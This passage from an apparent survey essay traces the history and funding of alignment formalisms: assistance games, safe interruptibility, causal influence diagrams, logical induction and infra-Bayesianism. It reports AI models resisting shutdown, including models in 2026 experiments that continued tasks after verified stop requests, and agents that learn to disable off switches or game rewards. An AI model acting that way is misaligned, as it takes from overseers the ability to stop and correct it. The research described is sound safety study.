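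According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier experiments on assistance games used small grid worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer, and tasks such as collecting lemons or gemstones. They write that researchers had "largely dismissed" the approach for complex settings. An entry in a survey of AI safety research gives a rough idea of its wider influence, though citation counts would be a better measure. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* names five researchers, two of whom, Russell and Anca Dragan, co-wrote the 2016 papers. The formalism is under study, but no large laboratory appears to have said that it trains its main models by solving an assistance game.

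### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues, a Berkeley team that includes Russell and Dragan, set out to show that the game could be solved at a larger scale. In their test, a person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. Both can place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Each correct block earns the pair a point and each wrong one loses them a point. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

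The team began with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from rewards without planning ahead. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and building little was the easiest way to avoid losing points. A guess that is right 40% of the time loses 0.2 points on average. After many adjustments, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house. One of those adjustments rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and the team warned that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant might prevent the person from building to collect the points itself.

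AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which looks ahead by simulating sequences of moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and the scoring, but an assistant has to predict what the person will do next and which blocks are right. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both from the history of play, then uses those predictions to search ahead. For the goal, the network gives a probability for each of ten block types in each of the 1,100 cells. These 11,000 numbers approximate a probability distribution over all possible houses.

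The method also needs a simulated person for the assistant to practise with. The team recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of how people build. Models that only maximized reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. The best model combined imitation of the recordings with some planning.

With that simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. Another assistant, trained like the early stages of a language model by pretraining on simulated building sessions and then supervised training on an expert helper's actions, built 3% and saved about four actions. Then 16 people each built a house alone, with each AI assistant and with a human expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the supervised assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They particularly liked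 that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

The experiment shows that a university group can solve an assistance game with a vast number of goals and that the resulting assistant helps real people. It doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF, because the team did not run RLHF. They explain that RLHF usually compares single responses, and nobody can easily judge whether one step to the left is more helpful than one step up. The supervised assistant was also at a disadvantage, because it had only nine recorded sessions with the expert to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise at length in simulation. The experiment did not test the claim that training on assistance games removes the incentive to deceive.

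Both this system and its simulated partner are closer to Fern's 2014 model than to the full game of 2016. The team fixed the simulated person's behaviour and then trained the best assistant for it, so the person doesn't plan how to teach. That planning was the main novelty of the Berkeley work, and dropping it made the problem easier.

### Language models in the human's place

Laidlaw and colleagues sketched, as future work, how the recipe might apply to chatbots. One language model would play a user with a task, a second would be the assistant, and a third would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user if the judge knew the real task.

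Part of this has since happened. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, define a conversational assistance game and note that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, cannot handle goals stated in ordinary language. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model list a few guesses about what the user wants and weight them. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, estimates how much better the assistant would do afterwards, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On a household planning task, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. However, it looks only one step ahead, and it guides an already trained model rather than training one.

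The group works in Singapore and Oxford, so interest in the formalism has spread beyond Berkeley. Other researchers are training language models in settings with a similar structure. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) rewards an assistant for helping a simulated user whose exact meaning is hidden from it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains a model to ask a simulated user for missing details, and *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) lists several more projects that train agents with simulated users. Some of this work uses reinforcement learning without the explicit planning that AssistanceZero needed, probably because a pretrained language model can already guess fairly well what people want, whereas the Minecraft assistant had to learn that from scratch.

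Theory has advanced at Berkeley as well. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game that a human and an assistant repeat many times. If the human has ten possible preferences and each player has five actions, there are 5 to the power 15, or about 31 billion, possible pairs of policies. The paper gives efficient algorithms that, over many rounds, achieve on average at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best pair's reward. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false. However, the guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too, which few users would do.

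### Computation, the wrong sponsor or too little time

There is a strong case that computation held the formalism back. After nine years of prestige and grants, assistance games could still handle only about ten goals, and the first big advance came from a new algorithm. Under the rule that the number of operations a formalism requires counts towards its merit, this was a weakness of the formalism itself, and institutional backing did not make up for it. Still, a determined group could probably have done the Minecraft work two or three years earlier, since AlphaZero dates from 2017 and the techniques that AssistanceZero borrowed for tracking beliefs and imitating people date from 2021 and 2022.

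Academic backing may also have been the wrong kind. Open Philanthropy's two main grants to the Center averaged $1.75 million a year, compared with $10 million a year to OpenAI, which also had language models and products to use a training method in. Yet developers adopted direct preference optimization, which came from a university, because they already had the data for it. An assistance game would have required them to simulate users over whole conversations. Even a rich laboratory would have had trouble doing this before about 2022, when language models became good enough to play a user. Timing is therefore at least as good an explanation as the type of sponsor.

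It may be too early to judge whether industry will adopt assistance games. About 11 years passed between Akrour's first experiments with rankings and InstructGPT, and the first assistance game paper from Berkeley is ten years old. Simulated users now supply much of what the formalism lacked. If a large developer starts training its main models with users who have hidden goals, it will be using the mathematics of assistance games, even if it never mentions them. It would then be hard to tell whether the Center's work had led to this or whether engineers had reinvented the game because their chatbots kept misunderstanding people.

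## Safe interruptibility and causal influence diagrams: two formalisms from one laboratory

Unlike assistance games and RLHF, safe interruptibility and causal influence diagrams had the same main sponsor, DeepMind, whose safety researchers developed both with help from Oxford. Many newspapers covered safe interruptibility in 2016, but it is now dormant. The diagrams date from 2019, and researchers are still finding new uses for them.

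### How interruptions can spoil learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to switch the robot off and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying a box is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the robot learns from the interruption as if it were part of the task. A more capable agent might learn to disable the switch.

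Orseau and Armstrong's framework, unlike the off-switch game, gives the robot no choice about the switch. They took the reward to be correct and studied only whether interruptions distort what the agent learns. They treated an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour rather than an event in the world. It has three parts:

- a rule for when an interruption may start, for instance when an operator sends a signal;
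- a policy that the agent must follow while it lasts, such as stopping all movement;
- a probability, θ, that the interruption takes hold once the operator has sent the signal.

An agent is safely interruptible if θ, the probability that a triggered interruption takes effect, can rise gradually to 1 while the agent still learns to behave as though it would never be interrupted again. This must hold for any rule that triggers interruptions and any policy imposed during them.

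The third part makes the switch sometimes fail on purpose, which is odd in a safety device. Without these failures, a robot that someone stops on every trip outside would never learn what carrying boxes is worth. In the most general case that Orseau and Armstrong treat, θ is 1 − 1/log(t + 1) at step t, so after a million steps the agent still ignores about 7% of the signals. They left open whether θ could rise faster.

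### Why Q-learning qualifies and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms that estimate how much reward each action will bring in the long run. Q-learning updates its estimate for an action using the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, even if the agent does something else. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next.

In a small example from the 2016 paper, an agent chooses between a steady job that pays 0.9 per step and a better one that pays 1, and each step counts half as much as the one before. The better job is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2, and the steady job is worth 1.8. Suppose an operator never interrupts the steady job but interrupts the better one at its second step half the time, and the agent earns nothing for that step. Q-learning still values the better job at 2, because the forced action is never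 the best one available. Sarsa includes the forced action in its average, so it values the better job at 1 + 0.25 + 0.5, or 1.75, and chooses the steady job.

To repair Sarsa, it is enough to have it update with an action drawn from its own policy, instead of the forced one, when an operator interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that this variant is safely interruptible. They proved a somewhat weaker result for an idealized, uncomputable agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a program could simulate. They did not know whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, could be repaired as easily. This was an important gap because many of the algorithms developers now use to train language models on rewards are policy-search methods.

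### Headlines and follow-ups

Newspapers called the work "Google's big red button". The label was misleading because the difficulty lies in training an agent that does not learn to avoid the button, rather than in installing one. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presented the result as a new approach to corrigibility, meaning that an agent lets people correct it. Safe interruptibility began with a conference paper whose authors had the backing of three institutions, and it received more publicity than most alignment theory.

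Follow-ups to safe interruptibility were most frequent in 2017. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the definition to several agents that learn at the same time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* turned it into a test in which an agent can press a button that disables interruptions, and a safely interruptible agent has no reason to press it. According to the paper, Q-learning passes in principle, but Sarsa and policy-gradient methods do not pass unless modified.

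In 2021 Eric Langlois and DeepMind's Tom Everitt published a more general study of what learning algorithms do when people override their actions. Since then, researchers have mostly cited the definition of safe interruptibility without developing it. Armstrong and Orseau had already turned to other work. In 2020 they co-wrote a paper on the pitfalls of learning a reward while acting on it, which Everitt counts among the early applications of causal influence diagrams.

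### Shutdown experiments on language models

Interest in shutdown returned once language models began to work as agents. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and observed how seven models responded. They tested six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 trials across the seven models. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their real operator.

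GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3% of trials on any of the three sets of recordings. The open model Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 11.7% of trials on a set of command-line tasks. In a smaller experiment on those tasks without the signature check, Qwen failed in 47.5% of trials and Fable 5 in 23%, up from zero. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and continued anyway, often because they put the unfinished task first.

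These experiments do not use the 2016 definition. Biyani and colleagues measure the share of requests that a model fails to obey, and mention Orseau and Armstrong only in a list of earlier proposals. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists Orseau and Armstrong's paper in its references. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) starts its history of the subject with the off-switch game.

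The omission is reasonable, because the experiments and the definition concern different things. Both lines of work use a digitally signed message, which Orseau and Armstrong had suggested as one way to trigger an interruption. But the agent in their framework cannot refuse, because another policy controls its actions once an interruption takes hold, and the only uncertainty is what the agent learns from the experience. The models in the 2026 trials had finished training and could refuse.

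The definition would matter during training. A developer could interrupt a model in many training episodes and then check whether it avoids interruptions more than a model trained without them. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals given in a model's instructions, and they warn that goals acquired in training might produce more resistance.

### Reading incentives off a graph

Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make better choices. Tom Everitt and his colleagues, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, began using them to predict what a trained system would do. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) contains the first version of this method, and *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) contains the mature one.

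A causal influence diagram is a graph with three kinds of node:

- **Chance nodes** stand for facts about the world that the agent does not set directly.
- **Decision nodes** stand for the agent's choices.
- **Utility nodes** stand for what the agent tries to maximize.

An arrow in a causal influence diagram means that one thing directly affects another, and the arrows never form a loop. An arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the value at the arrow's start when it chooses.

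Everitt and colleagues use the example of a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks, based on a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect the number of clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions.

Under the test, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the utility.

| Variable | Can the posts affect it? | Can it affect clicks? | Possible incentive to control it? |
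|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | No | Yes | No |
| Model of the original opinions | No | Yes | No |
| Opinions after seeing the posts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks | Yes | They are the utility | Yes |

An example with invented numbers illustrates such an incentive. Suppose that a calm user clicks on a mild post 30% of the time and on a divisive post 20% of the time, but the divisive post makes the user angry, and an angry user clicks on it 50% of the time. A recommender that maximizes clicks will show the divisive post. To test whether it gains by changing the user's opinions, imagine that it shows the same post to a user who still has the opinions that the mild post would have left. The click rate falls from 50% to 20%, so 30 percentage points come from the recommender's influence on opinions.

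The test needs only the diagram's arrows, which is useful because a designer usually knows them before knowing any numbers. But this also means the test can show only that an incentive is possible. If anger turned out to have no effect on clicking, the diagram would be the same but there would be no incentive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams cannot compare the strength of incentives, require knowing the causal relationships in advance, and cannot easily represent relationships that change over time.

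They also use the diagram to redesign the system. The recommender can maximize the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, rather than actual clicks. The diagram then has no arrow from the user's changed opinions to the utility. In the example, the predicted rates are 30% for the mild post and 20% for the divisive one, so the recommender shows the mild post. This works only if the prediction describes the original user. A model trained on clicks from users whom earlier posts had already angered might predict 50% for the divisive post and bring the problem back.

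The first version of the test, which Everitt's group proposed in 2019, was whether an agent would gain from being able to set a variable at will. Even the original opinions, which the recommender cannot change, would have passed. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) added the requirement that the agent's decision be able to affect the variable.

### What researchers have done with the diagrams

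In late 2020 Everitt and Ryan Carey, who had earlier tested quantilizers, founded the Causal Incentives Working Group to develop the approach, as FHI announced at the time. The group lists 20 papers from 2019 to 2024, a Python library for analysing diagrams and a package for drawing them. Its list includes most of the applications in the table.

| Year | Problem | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
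| 2019 | Competing designs for safe advanced AI | Modelled them with the same kind of diagram |
| 2021 | Reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with its own reward | Analysed several forms of the problem |
| 2021 | Interruptions and other human interventions | Traced their effects to the causal assumptions of learning algorithms |
| 2022 | Fairness | Found when a predictor becomes unfair although its training labels are fair |
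| 2022 | Manipulation of users | Designed objectives that reward an outcome but not every way of reaching it |
| 2022–2023 | Deception | Defined it and tested the definition on learning agents and language models |
| 2023 | Finding agents | Proposed a test for whether a system contains an agent |
| 2024 | Intention | Linked a formal definition to behaviour that can be observed in language models |
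| 2025 | Safer language-model agents | Had the model build a diagram of its task and revise it while working |
| 2026 | Planning, economics and honesty | Extended the diagrams to each field |

The fairness work uses a companion test to identify variables that an agent has an incentive to respond to. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade, so the best predictor will respond to race even though race is not an input. Gender has no effect on grades in the example, so using it would not improve the predictions. Removing the high school from the inputs removes the incentive to respond to race.

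A designer may want an agent to have an incentive to respond when someone presses a shutdown button. Carey's *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024) starts from the worry that an AI system might ignore or manipulate shutdown instructions. People who worked with causal influence diagrams thus continued to study the subject of safe interruptibility.

*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) applies causal influence diagrams while the system is running. A language model lists the outside factors, its available actions and its goals, connects them in a diagram, and consults it before acting. It then corrects the diagram based on what happens. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) uses the diagrams for agents that must plan with incomplete information while conditions change, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision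 Processes* (2026) extends them towards economics. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm for building the diagrams.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if the feedback is always correct. Suppose that a system answers questions about the weather from readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check an answer about temperature, but nobody recorded whether the sun shone. An honest system would give its best guess about the sun, while another might give whatever answer its evaluators would accept as true. Both could give the same answers to every question the developers can check, so feedback on those answers cannot favour the honest system.

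Critics have also found limits in causal influence diagrams. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), the basic diagrams assume that other agents' decisions have no causal effect on an agent's utility function, so interacting agents require game theory. Some researchers had already built a game-theoretic version, which *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) develops further. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the more practical complaint that the diagrams describe the incentives a system already has, whereas a developer may want to add one and measure whether behaviour changes.

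These papers established causal influence diagrams as a research subject. Researchers have so far used them mainly to clarify concepts, and no large laboratory appears to rely on them to design the objectives of its main models.

### How much of this work comes from outside DeepMind

The working group drew on people and money from outside Google DeepMind, although Everitt is an author of 18 of the 20 papers on its list. At least nine of the 20 have a first author who worked at Oxford or Imperial College London. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) names 13 members of the group, only two of them at Google DeepMind. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges support from the Leverhulme Trust and Canada's science research council.

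The list leaves out most work by other people. *A causal perspective on AI deception in games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), for example, had no DeepMind co-author. Adding that paper and ten others from 2020 to 2026 that use or extend the diagrams brings the total to 31, of which at most 11 lack a DeepMind author, so probably between a tenth and a third of the papers come entirely from outside the laboratory. The share from people with no link to the group is smaller, because Francis Rhys Ward was a member by 2023 and Carey spent part of 2022 as a DeepMind intern.

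### Why only one kept developing

The two formalisms received different amounts of staff time. Orseau and Armstrong produced one main paper on interruptibility and turned to other subjects, while Everitt kept developing the diagrams for years with a senior co-author at DeepMind and a steady supply of doctoral students from universities. A group that maintains software and meets regularly can keep a formalism going through periods when nobody else is interested. Publicity cannot explain why the diagrams lasted longer, since interruptibility made headlines and still went dormant. The laboratory's name cannot explain it either, since both formalisms had it.

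Still, a working group needs problems to work on. Safe interruptibility is a single property that a learning algorithm either has or lacks, and Orseau and Armstrong's first paper on it determined whether the two best-known algorithms have it. They left open policy search and interruptions that the agent knows about in advance and ought to prepare for, such as an hour's shutdown every night, but few researchers took up these problems. Causal influence diagrams, by contrast, can be applied to each new concern about AI, such as fairness, deception or honesty, and each application can become a new paper. This generality counts as merit by the standard used for the other formalisms, and it probably did more than the working group to keep the diagrams in use. It also helped to create the group, because researchers with different interests could all use the same tool.

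Work on safe interruptibility had already thinned out by 2018, years before anyone worried about chatbots refusing to stop, so language models cannot have caused the decline. They may explain why researchers did not return to the definition when shutdown became a popular subject in 2025. The proofs cover agents that learn the value of each action by trying everything repeatedly, which is not how developers train language models. The diagrams are equally dated in one respect, since they describe an ideal agent that maximizes its utility. But a researcher can draw a diagram for a language model without knowing how anyone trained it, so newer systems gave researchers more problems to study this way.

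## Logical induction, infra-Bayesianism and singular learning theory: strong mathematics without a large laboratory

DeepMind employed the people who developed safe interruptibility and causal influence diagrams. No large laboratory did the same for logical induction, infra-Bayesianism or singular learning theory, although all three rest on difficult theorems. Researchers now compute a quantity from singular learning theory for trained networks. A small group still publishes on infra-Bayesianism. Most people who mention logical induction cite it or borrow its central idea.

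### Prices for unproved sentences

A person can know exactly how a computer program works and still be unsure of its output, because nobody has had time to run it. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without computing it.

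In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and three colleagues at MIRI proposed a weaker standard that a reasoner with limited time can meet. They treat each sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence as the share's price. Every day a slow theorem prover adds to the list of proved sentences, and the reasoner publishes new prices. Traders, which can be any strategies computable in polynomial time, then buy and sell at those prices.

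A trader's holdings have a value under each way of settling the open questions that is consistent with what the theorem prover has shown so far. The trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

This single condition is enough to make the prices sensible. Suppose the price of some conjecture kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents. A trader who bought one share at 40 and sold it at 60 would gain 20 cents on each swing and never risk more than 40 cents, so its profits would be unlimited. The price must therefore settle down. Or suppose the reasoner kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents for ever larger n. If nobody has a quick way to predict these digits, a tenth of the shares pay out, and a trader who buys them all gains 5 cents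 a share on average. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents. Similar arguments show that the prices become consistent with one another in the limit, and that the reasoner learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Earlier writers, going back at least to I. J. Good in 1950, had asked for several of these properties separately.

The main theorem is that a computer program can produce such prices. The program sets two procedures against each other:

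- **The trading firm** combines all efficient traders into one. It limits how much each may lose, and gives each later trader on its list a smaller share of the money.
- **The market maker** looks at the firm's combined orders for day n and searches for prices at which they can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, however the open questions turn out.

The market maker can always find such prices because traders must change their orders smoothly as prices change. If the firm buys a share below 60 cents and sells it above, it does not trade at 60 cents. If it would buy at any price, the market maker charges the full dollar, and the purchase cannot make money. The firm's gains are then at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 on the second and 12.5 on the third, and they never add up to more than a dollar. No single trader can make unlimited profits, because the firm copies a fixed fraction of each trader's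 orders and would then make unlimited profits too.

The program would take far too long to run. It finds prices by trying one set after another and checking each against every combination of truth values for the sentences being priced, and 100 sentences have about 10³⁰ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also proved that part of the difficulty remains whatever program one uses, because no computable rule can give, for each provable sentence, a date by which its price will be close to $1. Such a rule would let one decide whether any sentence is provable by watching its price until that date, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do that.

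### The money that followed the theorem

Open Philanthropy had examined MIRI closely just before the paper appeared. MIRI submitted five results it considered particularly noteworthy, four of them written up. The foundation had four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each written result. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. According to Open Philanthropy, the reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one paper on formal proof impressed its reviewer. The advisers' discussion suggested that an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce about the same amount of work in one to three years. They also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

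Logical induction was the fifth result. MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so no outside reviewer saw it. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at the foundation, heard a presentation and wrote reviews. The foundation gave MIRI $500,000 for one year instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. This was still the largest grant MIRI had received (MIRI, 2016).

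Dewey, who led the foundation's work on technical AI safety, had spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme. In 2017 he published his own assessment of its attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. He started with a roughly 25% chance that such a description would apply to early advanced AI systems. He knew of no complete axiomatic theory that had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system, and his main example of one that hadn't was AIXI, a well-known mathematical definition of an ideal agent. He lowered the figure to 20% because he would have expected very promising work to win over more AI researchers. He then halved it to 10% because he thought that training AI systems on human judgements, as RLHF does, would probably leave little for MIRI's theory to contribute.

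Dewey saw the remaining 10% as a reason to fund the research. Other funders were ignoring it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size to find out whether he was wrong. Nate Soares, MIRI's director, replied that AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used. He expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help in the way that Bayesian reasoning helps in machine learning, by showing which tools suit a problem and whether a solution is getting closer.

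In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years and said it aimed to cover about half of the institute's budget. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two reasons. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher regarded as outstanding in the field. The foundation had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. The balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of MIRI's research. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) also links the change of view to the logical induction paper.

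| Open Philanthropy grant | Sum | Years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2016 | $500,000 | 1 | $0.50 million |
| Russell's centre at Berkeley, 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 | $1.11 million |
| MILA, Montreal, 2017 | $2,400,000 | 4 | $0.60 million |
| MIRI, 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 | $1.25 million |
| MIRI, 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 | $1.33 million |

After one good review, Open Philanthropy paid MIRI about twice as much a year for work on AI safety as it paid MILA, Yoshua Bengio's deep learning institute. Open Philanthropy (2017) considered Bengio's group among the best in the world. MILA had other sources of money, so the grants don't show the relative size of the two institutes. The 2019 grant to MIRI came on top of the 2017 one, although Open Philanthropy saw the arguments for and against MIRI much as before. It gave MIRI a further $7,703,750 in 2020, bringing the four general grants to $14.6 million.

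In this case merit attracted backing. The theorem impressed a qualified judge, whose opinion changed the funder's mind. Anyone who saw only that MIRI had both a famous theorem and a large grant might have guessed that the backing came first.

### What happened to logical induction afterwards

The grants paid MIRI's staff in general, and MIRI soon planned other work for them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) presented a shorter account of the criterion, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, at a conference on the theory of knowledge. In 2018 MIRI announced new lines of research whose results it would keep private by default, and in 2020 it reported that this research had largely failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, came to think that AI was advancing too fast for agent foundations to matter in time. In 2024 MIRI turned to policy and public communication,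 and its agent foundations researchers left to continue their work elsewhere.

The institute's income rose while its work on logical induction shrank, so the $14.6 million is a poor measure of how much backing the formalism had. Still, MIRI could have paid for more work on logical induction if it had thought that was the best use of its people.

Some researchers outside MIRI have used the idea. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended it from beliefs to decisions. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites the 2016 paper. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey written to recruit mathematicians, discusses logical induction in connection with programs that can read each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and two FairBots provably cooperate. A search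 for a proof either succeeds or fails, but an agent that meets an unfamiliar program may need to know how likely cooperation is before it finds a proof. A logical inductor's prices are one way to define that likelihood. The open problem Levine poses at the end of this discussion concerns the length of proofs and does not involve inductors.

Christiano was usually the most optimistic about MIRI of the foundation's advisers, and he had reviewed logical induction before it was public. When he later worked on a closely related problem, how to estimate a mathematical quantity from an incomplete argument, he chose a different starting point, treating two quantities as independent until someone gives an argument that they are related. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) builds on that proposal and explains how it differs from logical induction. A logical inductor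 learns which ways of assigning probabilities have done well so far, whereas a heuristic estimator is supposed to follow the content of the argument it is given. Christiano understood the theory and had no reason to be prejudiced against it, so his choice is better evidence about its merit than the indifference of people who never read the logical induction paper.

Logical induction belongs just inside the "under study" grade. New results appear every few years, mostly from people with some link to MIRI.

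### Infra-Bayesianism: planning for the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician then associated with MIRI, and Alexander Appel began publishing infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a series of forum posts. A Bayesian agent spreads its belief over a set of hypotheses, and the standard guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of them describes the world correctly. Kosoy and Appel wanted to remove this assumption. No real agent can meet it, because the world contains the agent itself and many other things at least as complicated.

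An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent values each plan by its expected result under whichever distribution in the set is worst for that plan. Suppose a hypothesis assigns an 80% chance of rain to even-numbered days and leaves the chance on odd-numbered days unspecified. A bet that pays $1 for rain on an even day is worth 80 cents. The same bet on an odd day is worth nothing, because the set includes a distribution under which it never rains on odd days. The agent can therefore use what it knows about even days without having to assign a probability to rain on odd ones.

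Economists had studied this worst-case rule since the 1980s and knew that it can make an agent abandon its plans. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins $1. Otherwise the agent is told only that the ball isn't yellow, and wins $1 if it guesses the colour correctly.

| | Plan to guess red | Plan to guess black |
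|---|---|---|
| Worst case before the draw | 1/3 (no yellow balls) | 2/3 (every mixture gives the same) |
| Worst case after "not yellow", by the ordinary rule for updating | 1/3 (no yellow balls) | 0 (no black balls) |

Before the draw, the agent should plan to guess black. After it hears that the ball isn't yellow, the ordinary rule makes it abandon this better plan and switch to red. Kosoy and Appel's rule for updating prevents this by keeping two more numbers for each distribution: how probable the observation was, and what the agent would have won had it turned out differently. With 20 black balls, for instance, guessing black wins in 20 of 90 cases, and the agent would have won in the 40 yellow cases, which again makes 2/3. The agent therefore keeps to its plan. The theory's basic theorem is that planning and learning are consistent in this way, and the posts then apply it to problems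 in which other agents predict the agent's choices.

Since 2024 the work has moved from forum posts to papers in learning theory, the branch of computer science that proves how quickly an algorithm can learn. Kosoy's 2024 paper was on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In her version, each option has an unknown set of probability distributions, and an adversary can pick any one of them each round. Regret is how far the learner falls short of what it could have guaranteed itself if it had known the sets. If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, a learner that falls short by an average of 3% a round over 1,000 rounds will fall short by about 0.1% a round over a million. Kosoy proved bounds of this kind for some natural families of sets. In 2025 she and Appel presented a more general theory at the Conference on Learning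 Theory, one of the field's leading venues. Their upper and lower bounds on regret do not match, but they are close enough to determine which problems can be learned this way at a reasonable rate. The theory does not yet address how much computation the learner needs.

Kosoy and Appel wrote the main infra-Bayesianism papers, a few collaborators work on related problems, and small nonprofits have funded the work. It does not appear to have had any grant on the scale of MIRI's. Even so, infra-Bayesianism went from a vocabulary few outsiders knew to results that specialists in learning theory can referee, while the institute that first hosted it was withdrawing from the subject. It is the clearest case so far of a formalism that people kept studying with almost no backing. It also depends heavily on one person, as debate did at first.

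### Singular learning theory: the geometry of good solutions

Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician at the Tokyo Institute of Technology with no connection to AI alignment, developed singular learning theory from the late 1990s and set it out in a 2009 book. He wanted to know why classical statistics fails for models such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce exactly the same behaviour.

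In classical statistics, the best parameter setting is a single point, like the bottom of a bowl, and each parameter adds the same amount to a model's complexity penalty. In a neural network, the best settings form valleys, ridges and crossings. Watanabe measured their shape by how fast the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as ε, the error allowed above the minimum, decreases. If the volume shrinks like ε to the power λ, then λ is the learning coefficient. Three simple error surfaces with two parameters, x and y, illustrate this.

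| Error | Shape | Learning coefficient λ | Volume left when ε falls to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | Round bowl | 1 | 1/100 |
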